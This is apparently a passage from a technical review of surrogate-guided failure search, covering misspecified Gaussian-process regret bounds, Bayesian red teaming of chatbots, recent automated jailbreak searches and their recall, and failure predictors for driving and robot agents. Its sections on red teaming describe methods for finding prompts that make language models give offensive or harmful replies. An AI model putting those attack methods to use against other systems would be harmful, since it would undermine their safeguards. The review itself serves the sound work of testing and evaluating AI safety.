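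To bound the regret, the proof adds up the widths of the intervals. The regret of each query, measured on g, is at most twice the enlarged weight times the standard deviation at the queried input. Each query lowers the uncertainty around it, so the standard deviations at the queried inputs sum to at most √((2τ² + 1)γ_T T). Multiplying by 2ε√T/τ gives the misspecification term,

2(ε/τ) T √((2τ² + 1)γ_T)

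which is of order εT√γ_T. The rest of the bound is the usual one for a correct surrogate, of order B√(γ_T T) + γ_T√T. On the true function f, the regret can be larger by up to 2εT.

EC-GP-UCB needs to know ε in advance. If the search uses the ordinary bonus instead, the proof leaves an extra term for each query, (ε√t/τ) σ(x*). Uncertainty has to fall over time at queried inputs, but it may stay high at x* because the search may never query anything nearby. For a red team, x* might be the most severe failure, in a region the search avoids.

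### A search that doesn't need to know the error

The second algorithm, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, does not need ε as an input. It runs in episodes, starting with a single query and doubling the length each time.

1. At the start of an episode, the search discards its earlier data and begins with a fresh surrogate.
2. It repeatedly queries the remaining candidate with the highest predicted variance, without using the scores.
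3. When the episode ends, it fits the predicted mean to the episode's scores and computes ordinary confidence intervals.
4. It permanently removes every candidate whose upper bound lies below the highest lower bound.

Bogunovic and Krause call these intervals "hallucinated" because they ignore ε and may be wrong, so Step 4 can remove the best input, even after the first episode. The proof shows that at least one surviving input scores close to the best one removed. The gap on g is at most 2ε√((2 + 1/τ²)γ), where γ is the information gain for that episode's length. The total regret bound then has the same order as before, up to logarithmic factors.

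For a red team, the second step is useful because it spreads queries according to uncertainty, but the fourth is riskier. In the topic example, with the same weight of 5, the search would try the harmless-looking topic about 100 times in its first 2,000 queries, then drop it permanently, along with any failures it had not found. The proof only guarantees that the search keeps one high-scoring input, not every kind of failure. This guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. With ε = 0.01 and an episode of 8,192 queries, the search could remove an input that scores about 0.27 higher than anything it keeps.

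Permanent removal also requires a fixed pool of inputs. If the pool changes at random from query to query, Bogunovic and Krause instead run several copies of EC-GP-UCB, each with a different guess for ε. A controlling algorithm divides the queries among the copies and drops any copy whose scores fall too far below what its regret bound allows.

### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

No algorithm can eliminate a loss proportional to εT. Bogunovic and Krause consider a true function that is 0 everywhere except at a single point, where it equals ε. The zero function belongs to every kernel's class and differs from the true function by at most ε, so the surrogate's error is within the allowed limit. In a continuous space, a search will almost surely never query the exceptional point, so every query returns 0 and loses ε, for a total loss of εT.

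This is like Bull's hidden spike, except that it defeats every algorithm, including random search. In a finite pool the search can succeed, but if the failing input is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of success is only the share of the pool that the search tests.

The factor √γ_T is also unavoidable in general. Linear models are a special case of kernel models, and the unavoidable loss for a linear model with d parameters can be as large as ε√d T. But *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) proved that the factor disappears for an important group of kernels if the search fits many local surrogates instead of one global one.

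The algorithm starts with the whole search space as one region. It computes an upper confidence bound in each region using only the queries made there, and queries the input with the highest bound overall. When a region has received enough queries for its size, the algorithm halves it along every dimension and fits a new surrogate to each part. Because each surrogate uses only its own region's queries, errors in one region no longer distort predictions in another, and the enlarged bonus contains ε√N, where N is the number of queries in that region.

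The resulting bound is of order √(γ_T T) + εT, up to logarithmic factors. It requires that, when the kernel is restricted to a smaller cube, its eigenvalues shrink at a set rate and its eigenfunctions stay bounded. The eigenfunctions are the basic patterns that make up the kernel, and each eigenvalue measures how much its pattern contributes. Matérn kernels meet both conditions. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, the √(γ_T T) term grows more slowly than T in any number of dimensions, while the corresponding term in Bogunovic and Krause's bound does so only in fewer than five.

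Local fitting also addresses one cause of blind spots. A region without queries keeps its initial uncertainty, however many harmless answers the search has received in neighboring regions, so its upper confidence bound is high enough that the search will try it. But one split creates 1,024 regions in 10 dimensions and about 10^30 in 100, so the method isn't practical for high-dimensional text embeddings. The algorithm also needs ε as an input.

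Maran and Szepesvári obtain a related result for a search that chooses all its queries at random, then picks the input with the highest predicted score. The penalty is ε times the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which fitting the surrogate can magnify an error in the scores. In one dimension, this factor grows only logarithmically as the surrogate smooths the data less, provided the kernel's basic patterns are Fourier waves and faster waves contribute less. Ordinary Gaussian and Matérn kernels on a bounded space don't automatically meet these conditions, but periodic versions can.

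### One badly modelled topic removes the guarantee

ε is the surrogate's largest error anywhere, not its average error. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, and the surrogate predicts 19 of the 20 topics perfectly. If the last topic contains refusals that score −1 and a few severe failures that score 1, then ε is 1. That is the maximum on this scale, because a function that always predicts 0 is never off by more than 1.

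The table shows the EC-GP-UCB bound on average regret per query for the 20-topic surrogate, with τ = 1, noise of standard deviation 0.1, B = √20 and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. Average regret cannot exceed 2 on this scale, so a bound above 2 gives no information.

| Queries | Limit with a correct surrogate | Added if ε = 0.01 | Added if ε = 0.1 | Added if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.2 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 17 |
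| 20,000 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 2.9 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 36 |

With 200 queries, the bound is uninformative even if the surrogate is correct. With more queries, the bound for a correct surrogate falls, but the misspecification term rises with γ_T. That term alone exceeds 2 once ε√γ_T is above 0.58. At 20,000 queries, this happens at an ε of about 0.07, so a single topic whose scores differ by more than 0.14 is enough to make the bound uninformative.

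The improved bound of Maran and Szepesvári doesn't help much here. With ε = 1, its εT term is already half of the largest possible regret, before counting the constants and logarithmic factors that the bound omits.

Even when the bound is worthless, the search may find many failures on the 19 topics that the surrogate models well. But a red team can't use the bound to argue that it has missed nothing, and it can't check ε from its own queries. The function with a single exceptional point shows why, since its observed scores are identical to those of a function with no failures.

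### Low regret is not coverage

Even if a red team could verify that its regret was small, it would not know how many kinds of failure the search had missed. Suppose a chatbot has two classes of failure, one involving medical advice and one involving insults, and the worst inputs in both score 0.9, the highest score in the pool. A search that queries only the worst medical inputs has zero cumulative regret and zero simple regret, but it misses every failure involving insults.

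Regret also penalizes the queries that would reveal the other class. If harmless inputs score −1, each one queried adds 1.9 to the regret. A random sample from a pool with 1% failures has an average regret of about 1.9 per query, although it gives every failing input the same chance of selection. If a third class of milder failures scores 0.4, each query that finds one adds 0.5 to the regret, so an algorithm that minimizes regret should avoid that class.

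The confidence intervals used in the proofs are more useful than the final regret bound because they hold at every input at once. With reliable values of ε and B, a red team could list every input whose upper bound plus ε exceeds the failure threshold. The list would show which parts of the pool it had not ruled out, including classes that score lower than the best failure found. The difficulty is again ε. If ε is 1 and failures are scores above 0, an input's upper bound must be below −1 to rule out a failure, and no score is that low.

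### Wrong prior means

Worst-case bounds don't show how much harm a wrong surrogate usually does. Rodemann and Augustin (2024), in *Imprecise Bayesian optimization*, tested this on 50 standard functions with between one and seven input dimensions. They changed one part of the Gaussian process at a time and ran 20 queries after 10 random starting points, repeating each search 40 times. For each part, they measured the gap in average results between the best and worst settings.

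The parameters of the prior mean, which is the score the surrogate predicts before it has data, made the most difference. They accounted for 78 on a scale where the effects of all four parts add up to 200. The type of kernel accounted for 68, the form of the prior mean (constant or linear, for instance) for 42, and the kernel's parameters for 11. These values depend on how widely Rodemann and Augustin varied each part, a choice they acknowledge was subjective. They still consider the comparison between the prior mean's parameters and the kernel's parameters valid because they changed both by the same factors.

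They also proved regret bounds for a wrong prior mean, assuming that the true function is a draw from a Gaussian process. Queries gradually correct the mean, but some error remains far from the data, so in general the bound grows linearly with the number of queries. If the remaining error never exceeds the surrogate's standard deviation at the same input, the bound grows more slowly than the number of queries. Both are upper bounds, so the linear one doesn't prove that a search with a wrong mean loses that much.

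In the experiments, a wrong mean sometimes sped up the search. For a red team, the risk is a mean that is too low, because predictions in untested regions stay close to it. If the best score so far is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the expected improvement in an untested region is 0.12 with a prior mean of 0, but only 0.0001 with a prior mean of −0.9. When failures are rare, a red team that estimates the mean from its first queries will usually get a low value. Rodemann and Augustin warn more generally that the mean that best fits the data may not be the best for the search. Their remedy uses a set of prior means and adds a bonus where the resulting predictions differ, but so far it works only for functions of one variable.

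### Tempering an overconfident surrogate

Another remedy is to make the surrogate learn less from each score. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) raises the likelihood of the observed scores to a power α between 0 and 1. For a Gaussian process, this is the same as dividing the assumed noise variance by α. With α = 0.1, the assumed variance is ten times larger, so the surrogate's uncertainty shrinks more slowly.

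The paper illustrates the idea with a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with two equally high peaks, at about 0.40 and 0.60, where the score is 0.93. Each search used probability of improvement, an acquisition function that considers how likely a query is to beat the best score but not by how much. After 10 iterations, the search with α = 0.1 had reached an observed score of 0.97, slightly above the true maximum because of noise. The searches with α = 0.5 and α = 1 had reached only 0.82.

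This is weaker evidence about blind spots than it may seem. The function's third-highest peak reaches only 0.59 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the ordinary search, which scored 0.82, had almost certainly found one of the two tallest peaks and was slow to climb it. The best score also doesn't show whether a search found one of the tall peaks or both.

Li and Luo proved that tempering with a smaller α reduces the part of the regret bound that comes from noise but can increase the part that depends on the function's norm, so the smallest α isn't always best. Their proof assumes a fixed α and a true function that fits the kernel, so it doesn't cover misspecification in the sense of ε.

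In practice, they choose α during the search by comparing the surrogate's stated uncertainty with its actual errors:

α = min{1, √[(average predicted variance + noise variance) / (average predicted variance + average squared error)]}

The rule averages over the inputs queried so far, using the prediction made just before each query. If the average predicted variance is 0.01, the noise variance is 0.0025 and the average squared error is 0.05, α is about 0.46. α equals 1, and the search proceeds as usual, only if the average squared error is no larger than the noise variance.

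This rule can detect overconfidence only in regions the search has tested. If the search concentrates on one class of failures and the surrogate predicts their scores well, α moves toward 1, even if the surrogate is badly wrong about an untested region. Lowering α raises uncertainty everywhere, but often not by much, and not at all if the surrogate assumes no noise. In the earlier example, one noise-free harmless answer cut the standard deviation at a very similar untested input from 0.6 to 0.1. If the answer has noise of standard deviation 0.1, the standard deviation at that input falls only to 0.14. Setting α to 0.46 raises it to 0.17, so a failure is still more than five standard deviations above the prediction of −0.9.

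Tempering improved ordinary optimization in many of the experiments. Li and Luo tested 61 versions of 47 benchmark functions with four kinds of noise and three acquisition functions. In 9 of the 12 combinations, tempered search had the lower final regret on more functions than untempered search did. Under Gaussian noise with expected improvement, its final regret was lower on 39 functions and higher on 17. Results were mixed when the noise had occasional extreme values.

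### When a wrong kernel does little harm

Some errors in the surrogate hardly matter. *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) presents a rule that ends a search once a regret bound computed from the surrogate falls below a chosen tolerance. In one test, the search optimized random two-dimensional functions drawn from a Matérn process of smoothness 1.25, using a surrogate that assumed a smoothness of 1.5 or 2.5. All 200 runs ended within 0.1 of the highest score, and the rule saved between 22% and 56% of the queries.

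The test favoured the search in two ways. It allowed up to 128 queries, which can cover a two-dimensional space fairly well. The functions were also equally rough everywhere, so a mistake about smoothness would affect the regions the search visited as much as those it skipped. A pool with a small class of failures in an otherwise harmless part isn't equally rough everywhere.

The same rule did worse in six dimensions when the search had to learn the kernel's parameters from its own queries. Wang and colleagues aimed for a success rate of 95%, but only 72% of runs were within the tolerance when the rule stopped them, and 60% in a second test with noisier scores. Every run succeeded when the search used its full budget of 512 queries. The surrogate's kernel was of the right type in both tests, yet the regret bound computed from it often indicated success too early.

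## Bayesian red teaming of chatbots, 2023

The results so far concern mathematical functions, but in 2023 Lee and colleagues ran the same kind of search on real chatbots. Their method, Bayesian red teaming, used a Gaussian process to choose 20,000 prompts from pools of up to a million. The chatbots are long out of date, so the failure rates don't carry over to current models. But the researchers also measured how often random prompts from each pool caused failures, so we can estimate how many failures the search missed.

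### The target, the pools and the scorer

The main target was BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot for open-ended conversation. A classifier trained to recognize offensive dialogue scored each prompt and its reply together on a scale from −1 to 1, and scores above 0 counted as failures. BlenderBot always generated its most probable next word, so each prompt had a fixed result and each pool had a fixed number of failing prompts.

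Lee and colleagues built the largest pool by having the language model Bloom extend a list of questions to ask someone until they had a million different ones. They generated another 500,000 the same way with the model OPT-66B. The remaining pools came from dialogue datasets, with 116,000 utterances from ConvAI2 and 63,000 each from Empathetic Dialogues and Bot Adversarial Dialogue.

### How the search chose prompts

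A pretrained model converted each prompt into an embedding. The surrogate compared embeddings with a Matérn kernel that had a separate length scale for each number in the embedding, so it could learn to weight some numbers more heavily than others.

The search started with 50 random prompts. In the Bloom pool, there was a 67% chance that none of these would produce a failure. The surrogate can still learn from a start without failures, because harmless replies also differ in their scores.

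1. The search selected up to 1,000 of the prompts already tried, adding at each step the one least similar to those it had selected.
2. It refitted the surrogate, including the kernel's parameters, to the scores of the selected prompts.
3. It computed the expected improvement of the untried prompts, with a penalty for wording that resembled earlier failures.
4. From the 200 prompts with the highest values, it picked a batch of 10 that the surrogate considered unlike one another.
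5. It sent the batch to the target and recorded the scores.

Step 1 keeps the computation manageable, since the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of scores. By the end, the surrogate used only 1,000 of nearly 20,000 scores. If a harmless prompt drops out of this subset, the standard deviation around it rises again, and the search can return to a region it had dismissed. But the selection favours isolated prompts, so a single harmless answer from a little-tested region will tend to stay in the subset. Step 2 re-estimates the surrogate's scale from the search's own queries, which is the practice Bull's theorem addresses.

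The penalty in step 3 uses BLEU, a measure of how many words and pairs of adjacent words a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score when each text in a set is compared with all the others, so a lower value means more varied wording. The search maximizes

f(x) − λ g(x)

where f(x) is the failure score and g(x) is the Self-BLEU of the failures found so far with x added. The search can compute g(x) without querying the target. The penalty therefore lowers the predicted mean by λ g(x) and leaves the standard deviation alone.

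The weight λ started at 0.3 for the standard method. The search raised λ by 1% whenever the Self-BLEU of its failures exceeded a target, and lowered λ by about 1% whenever their Self-BLEU was more than one point below the target. Lee and colleagues set the target 0.1 below the Self-BLEU of randomly found failures.

The method also changed the best score so far, which a new prompt had to beat, by counting every failure as 0, however severe. A severe failure in one region no longer made milder ones elsewhere look worthless, but the search still could not reach regions that the surrogate model had confidently dismissed.

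An editing variant could test prompts outside the pool. One Gaussian process predicted the highest score that editing each prompt could produce, and another predicted the scores of the edited versions. The search picked a prompt and replaced up to three words, one at a time, choosing the replacement with the highest expected improvement. A language model supplied candidate words that fitted the sentence. The search sent only the final version to the target.

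### Results on BlenderBot

On the Bloom pool, 0.8% of random queries produced a failure, compared with 10.3% for the standard search and 39.1% for the editing variant. The failures found by the two searches also varied slightly more in wording than those found by random queries, with a Self-BLEU of 50.8 for the standard search and 48.6 for the editing variant, against 51.6 for random queries.

Lee and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They ran the classifier on the prompts alone and queried the 20,000 it rated most offensive. On the Bloom pool, 7.8% of these queries succeeded. Giving the surrogate the same ratings as an extra input raised its success rate from 10.3% to 12.4%.

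Offensive wording explains only part of the search's success. After every prompt that the classifier rated offensive was removed, the surrogate with ratings still succeeded 6.4% of the time, about ten times the random rate of 0.6%.

The classifier used to score failures was unreliable. Human raters judged 500 queries that the editing variant had made from ConvAI2 prompts. The classifier flagged 224 as failures and a majority of the raters flagged 186, but only 131 were in both groups. The classifier missed 30% of the failures that the raters recognized, and the raters rejected 42% of the ones it flagged. The recall estimates below count a query as a failure if the classifier flagged it.

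### How much the search found

One stated aim of the study was "maximized test coverage", but it doesn't report recall. The published rates are enough for an estimate:

recall ≈ (success rate × number of queries) / (random failure rate × pool size)

In the Bloom pool, 0.8% of randomly sampled prompts failed, which implies about 8,000 failing prompts in the million. The standard search found 2,060 (10.3% of 20,000), or roughly a quarter of them. Allowing for rounding and sampling error, the pool holds between about 7,000 and 9,000 failing prompts, so recall was between 23% and 29%. The table gives this estimate for each pool.

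| Pool and size | Estimated failing prompts | Found by the standard search | Recall, standard search | Recall, random queries | Recall, most offensive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 2,060 | 26% | 2% | 20% |
| OPT-66B, 500,000 | 21,000 | 2,280 | 11% | 4% | 40% |
| ConvAI2, 116,000 | 1,280 | 860 | 67% | 17% | 75% |
| Empathetic Dialogues, 63,000 | 1,760 | 1,400 | 79% | 32% | 74% |
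| Bot Adversarial Dialogue, 63,000 | 15,900 | 10,040 | 63% | 32% | 72% |

Recall is higher on the small pools partly because 20,000 queries cover up to a third of the prompts in a pool. The surrogate beat random querying on every pool, but on three of the five, querying the most offensive prompts found more failures than the surrogate did.

The same calculation doesn't work for the editing variant, because its successes include edited prompts that were never in the Bloom pool. The variant found about 7,820 failures starting from that pool, but this doesn't mean it found nearly all of the 8,000. Nobody knows how many failing prompts lie within three word changes of a million questions.

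### When missed failures amount to a blind spot

The standard search missed about 5,940 failing prompts in the Bloom pool, but this alone doesn't show that it had a blind spot. Some missed prompts may have ranked just below those it tried, so a larger budget would have reached them. The diversity penalty also led the search to skip prompts whose wording resembled earlier failures. Some failures may be scattered too irregularly for any surrogate to predict them from an embedding. In any of these cases, the missed failures could be of the same kinds as the 2,060 the search found.

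A cluster of missed failures where the surrogate predicted low scores with little uncertainty would be evidence of a blind spot. To look for one, a red team would need the true scores of prompts that the search skipped and the surrogate's predictions for them, but the published results contain neither.

The results on the OPT-66B pool come closer to showing a blind spot. The 20,000 most offensively worded prompts, 4% of the pool, contained about 8,300 failures. The standard search found only 2,280 failures in the whole pool, so it missed at least 6,000 in this small and easily described group. When the surrogate received the offensiveness ratings as an input, the search's success rate rose from 11.4% to 52.5%.

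The low figure is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a single unlucky start can't explain it. The diversity penalty is also an unlikely cause. The failures had an average Self-BLEU of 44.3, well below the target of 47.2, so the search should have been reducing the penalty by the end. The pool and the embeddings can't be the whole cause either, because the same method succeeded 40.8% of the time on this pool against another chatbot, GODEL-large.

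The missed failures cluster, but the surrogate's predictions for them are unknown. It may have predicted with high confidence that they were not failures, or its uncertainty may have been about the same across the pool, so that small differences in the predicted mean steered the search elsewhere.

### Why success rate and Self-BLEU can't reveal a blind spot

A search can miss a whole class of failures even if it has low regret, a high success rate, or high recall over individual prompts. Suppose that 6,000 of the 8,000 failing prompts in a pool lead to insults and 2,000 lead to dangerous medical advice. A search that finds 2,060 of the insult prompts and none of the medical ones has the same 10.3% success rate and 26% recall as a search that finds 1,545 insult prompts and 515 medical ones. To tell the two searches apart, recall has to be computed separately for each class.

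Self-BLEU may not separate them either, because it compares words. A question about a neighbour and a question about a cousin's cooking can share almost no words and still provoke the same kind of insult. A search that finds 2,060 such questions can score as well as one that also finds the medical failures. The search also adjusts λ to push Self-BLEU toward a chosen target, so a good final value shows that the adjustment worked but doesn't show that the failures represent the pool.

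Both measures also use only the prompts that the search tried, so failures among the untried prompts can't change them.

### Success rates and diversity in 2025 and 2026

Red teams still use this kind of search. *Chatter Attack* (2026), for example, uses a Gaussian process and expected improvement to find prompts that make a language model waste computing resources. The usual measure of success hasn't changed much either. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) calls attack success rate a standard metric across the literature. It also lists recall, but as a measure of whether a detector flags the jailbreaks it is given.

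*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent successor to the 2023 method. Its search combines items from a collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for getting a model to answer them. A second language model turns each combination into a prompt. The surrogate is a small neural network that predicts the mean and variance of a combination's score from the embeddings. In each round, the search considers 500 random combinations, draws a score for each from its predicted distribution, and tries the one with the highest draw. A combination with a low mean can therefore still be chosen if its variance is high.

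Zymet and colleagues compared a cautious and an aggressive version, which differed in a parameter that scales the surrogate's variance. The table shows the results of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B.

| Measure | Random combinations | Cautious search | Aggressive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different harmful requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
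| Average similarity of those requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

The aggressive search had nearly three times as many successes as the cautious one but covered fewer different requests, using each about four times. Over time it concentrated on the areas where attacks worked. A red team that looked only at the success rate would choose the aggressive search despite its narrower coverage. Zymet and colleagues don't estimate how many of the 50,500 requests could have succeeded, so neither search has a recall figure.

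Papers on other recent search methods report similar measures. *Red-Bandit* (2025) learns which attack style works best on a target and reports the success rate and readability of the prompts. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) reports 2.5 times as many failures per query as random testing of meeting assistants. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a search guided by a single harmfulness score can keep selecting the same family of attacks.

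### What "coverage" means in these studies

Several papers report coverage, but they usually measure it against a list or grid that the researchers drew up. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the share of six preset threat categories in which the search found at least one failure. The method found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B and reached full coverage, but one failure per category would have been enough, even if each category contained hundreds more.

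*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer grid of 625 cells. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other measures how much authority the speaker claims. Coverage is the share of cells for which the search produced any prompt. Against Llama-3-8B, coverage was 5.28% for random search and 63.04% for a search designed to spread across the grid.

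A filled cell need not contain a failure. On GPT-5-Mini, the guided search filled 72.32% of the grid without finding any response above the harm threshold. Against GPT-OSS-20B, it filled 227 cells while another attack method filled 395. The guided search therefore left empty at least 168 cells for which prompts existed, so an empty cell isn't evidence of safety. The grid also has no axis for subject matter, so a search could fill every cell with requests about one topic. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses a similar grid of 25 cells, states that its coverage figure applies only to that grid, not to all possible failures.

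Some studies instead compare what different searches found. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write attacks. They periodically fine-tuned the target to refuse the attacks found so far and restarted the attacker, so that repeating old attacks no longer earned a reward. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time on a target fine-tuned to resist attacks from an earlier method that lacked these updates. The earlier method's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time on a target fine-tuned to resist the new method's attacks.

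This result is good evidence that the earlier search missed kinds of attack that the new one found, though it also depends on how well the fine-tuning generalized. It can't reveal kinds of attack that both searches missed. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) ran one search procedure with two different guiding scores, and on all four targets each version found some successful attacks that the other didn't.

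### A study that does report recall

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) compares surrogate-guided selection of test questions with random selection for estimating a model's average error from few examples. That estimate can be accurate even if the selection doesn't find most of the failures, but measuring recall requires knowing which failures it missed.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) collected 5 responses to each of 5,694 safety prompts from two models and used them to train a classifier to predict which prompts were likely to fail. The classifier then ranked the prompts that had produced no failure in 5 attempts. Separately, the study collected 150 responses to every prompt, whatever its rank.

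For Qwen 2.5 7B, 790 of the 4,923 prompts that had no failures in the short test failed at least once in the long one. The top tenth of the ranking contained 201 of these hidden failures, a recall of 25.4%. For Gemma 3n E4B, the top tenth contained 40 of 214, or 18.7%. A random tenth would contain 10% on average. The ranking was clearly useful, but a team that tested only the top tenth would have missed about three quarters of the hidden failures in Qwen and four fifths in Gemma.

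Broadwater and Broadwater found that a simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures, did almost as well as the classifier on Qwen. The top tenth of prompts contained 2.40 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth, compared with 2.54 times for the classifier. Much of the predictable risk therefore lies near failures a team has already seen, and failures unlike these are presumably harder to rank.

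The complete check took about 850,000 responses per model, far more than a red team with a limited budget could collect. Even so, a prompt that fails once in a thousand attempts has only a 14% chance of failing at least once in 150 attempts. The test was also easier than an adaptive search in one respect, because the classifier learned from an even sample of every prompt rather than from queries a surrogate had chosen. The recall figures count prompts, so they don't show whether the ranking missed a whole class of failures.

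None of the adaptive searches described here reports recall against an independent sample of its pool.

### Search efficiency and the population examined

Even complete recall would cover only the failures in the pool. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that comparisons between human and automated red teams confuse searching efficiently through a fixed set of harms with noticing that the set lacks a kind of harm. Automation is better at the first, but the second usually takes someone familiar with the setting where the missing harm occurs. Gaikwad proposes scoring the two abilities separately and listing the languages, jurisdictions and uses that each benchmark leaves out.

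The paper compares this with drug testing. From 1977 to 1993, US rules excluded most women who could become pregnant from early drug trials. The trials could be sound for the people they included and still fail to reveal risks to those they left out.

In a small experiment, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English requests led to an unsafe response, but 35 of the 375 translated ones did. A search confined to the English requests would therefore have found no unsafe responses, however good its surrogate model. The evidence is limited because a small classifier judged the responses, no Yoruba speaker checked the six unsafe Yoruba responses from one part of the test, and the translations are five versions of the same 75 requests rather than 375 independent ones.

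The 2023 results show a gap in Gaikwad's two scores, since a method can score high on efficiency and still have low recall within a fixed pool. On the Bloom pool, Bayesian red teaming was about 13 times as efficient as random testing but missed roughly three quarters of the failures, even though it could search the pool freely.

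## Failure predictors for driving and control agents

One test of a driving program or a robot controller can take minutes of simulation, or a physical trial that puts equipment at risk. Developers therefore use surrogates here too, often called "failure predictors". Their inputs are starting conditions, such as the shape of a road, the speed of a pedestrian or the pose of a robot. Developers can often estimate how common each condition is in ordinary use, so they can also use the search to estimate how often the system will fail. A blind spot then also makes that estimate too low.

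### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

A well-trained agent fails so rarely that testing it gives a surrogate almost no failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead used failures from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error over many attempts, called episodes, and the training log recorded which starting conditions had led to failure. They trained a neural network on this log to predict f(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x at a given stage of training.

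In one task, an agent drove a simulated racing car and failed if the car hit a wall. The starting condition was the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. In the other, an agent had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, starting from a given pose, and failed if it fell.

The search drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran the agent in the simulator only on the one with the highest predicted failure probability. It repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. The table gives medians over five agents.

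| Task | Random episodes per failure | Chosen episodes per failure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the predictor cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train it. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, which is more episodes than the agent's training took.

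These figures measure how quickly a search finds its first failure, so a search that can find only one kind of failure might score just as well. Stronger optimization also looks better by this measure. When Uesato and colleagues cut the humanoid batches to 1,000 conditions, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure rose from 33 to 173, while larger batches brought it below 33. They note that small batches draw tests from more of the input space, which gives some protection if the predictor is wrong.

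The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Data in *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) show how far off this assumption can be. The researchers reran most of the starting conditions in three agents' training logs with the fully trained agents. One agent parked a car, one kept a humanoid upright, and one steered a simulated car from camera images. On the humanoid task, 406 of the final agent's roughly 700 failures, more than half, occurred on conditions that the log recorded as passes. The share was about 44% for steering and 30% for parking.

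Some of these changes are due to chance, because each rerun was a single episode and an agent can pass one episode and fail the next from the same start. But training a surrogate on the log uses all of these conditions as evidence of safety, which lowers the predicted risk of failure for similar conditions.

### Guards against a wrong predictor

Uesato and colleagues kept the tests varied by choosing from random batches instead of searching for the single highest prediction anywhere. Their predictor tended to overestimate failure probabilities because it had learned from weaker agents. This helps as long as it overestimates by a similar factor everywhere, since the search uses only the order of the predictions.

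The humanoid predictor had a more direct safeguard. It compared each new pose with the 32 most similar poses in the log and averaged their outcomes, giving closer poses more weight. It also added a fixed amount of weight to both outcomes, so if none of the 32 poses was close, the fixed amounts dominated and the predicted failure probability moved toward 50%. That is extremely high for an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, so unfamiliar poses went to the front of the queue. This prevents a blind spot in regions the log doesn't cover, but gives no protection where the log contains many similar poses that earlier agents handled well.

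Uesato and colleagues also tested a search that replays the starting conditions that caused failures in training, most recent first. This search was often much faster than random testing, but for one of the humanoid agents none of the replayed conditions caused a failure. The agent had learned to handle those starting poses but still failed on others.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

A search can also reserve some of its queries for areas where its surrogate is uncertain. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) does this with a Gaussian process that predicts a failure probability f̂(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The search needs only a pass or fail from each test. In each round, it makes three queries, each chosen by a different acquisition rule. In the rules below, p(x) is how likely condition x is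 in ordinary operation, t is the round number, and a and λ are constants.

1. **Uncertainty exploration** tests the condition with the highest σ(x) p(x)^(1/(at)).
2. **Boundary refinement** tests the condition with the highest [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + λσ(x)] p(x)^(1/(at)). The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks where the predicted failure probability is 50%, so this rule traces the edges of the failure regions.
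3. **Failure region sampling** draws a condition at random from those where f̂(x) + λσ(x) is at least 0.5, favouring conditions that are common in operation.

The exponent 1/(at) shrinks toward zero as the search goes on, so the first two rules start with common conditions and gradually give rare ones equal weight.

Only the first rule ignores the predicted failure probability. If the surrogate predicts a region is harmless, the third rule excludes it and the second gives it low priority, but the first will still test it if σ is high there. The kernel therefore matters as much as before. Moss and colleagues fixed its parameters in advance and chose a rough Matérn kernel, which avoids the conditions behind Bull's and Yarotsky's counterexamples.

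Each rule's contribution was measured on an artificial problem with two separate square regions of failures, one less likely to occur in operation than the other. Each version of the search made 90 queries, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
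| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 25% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

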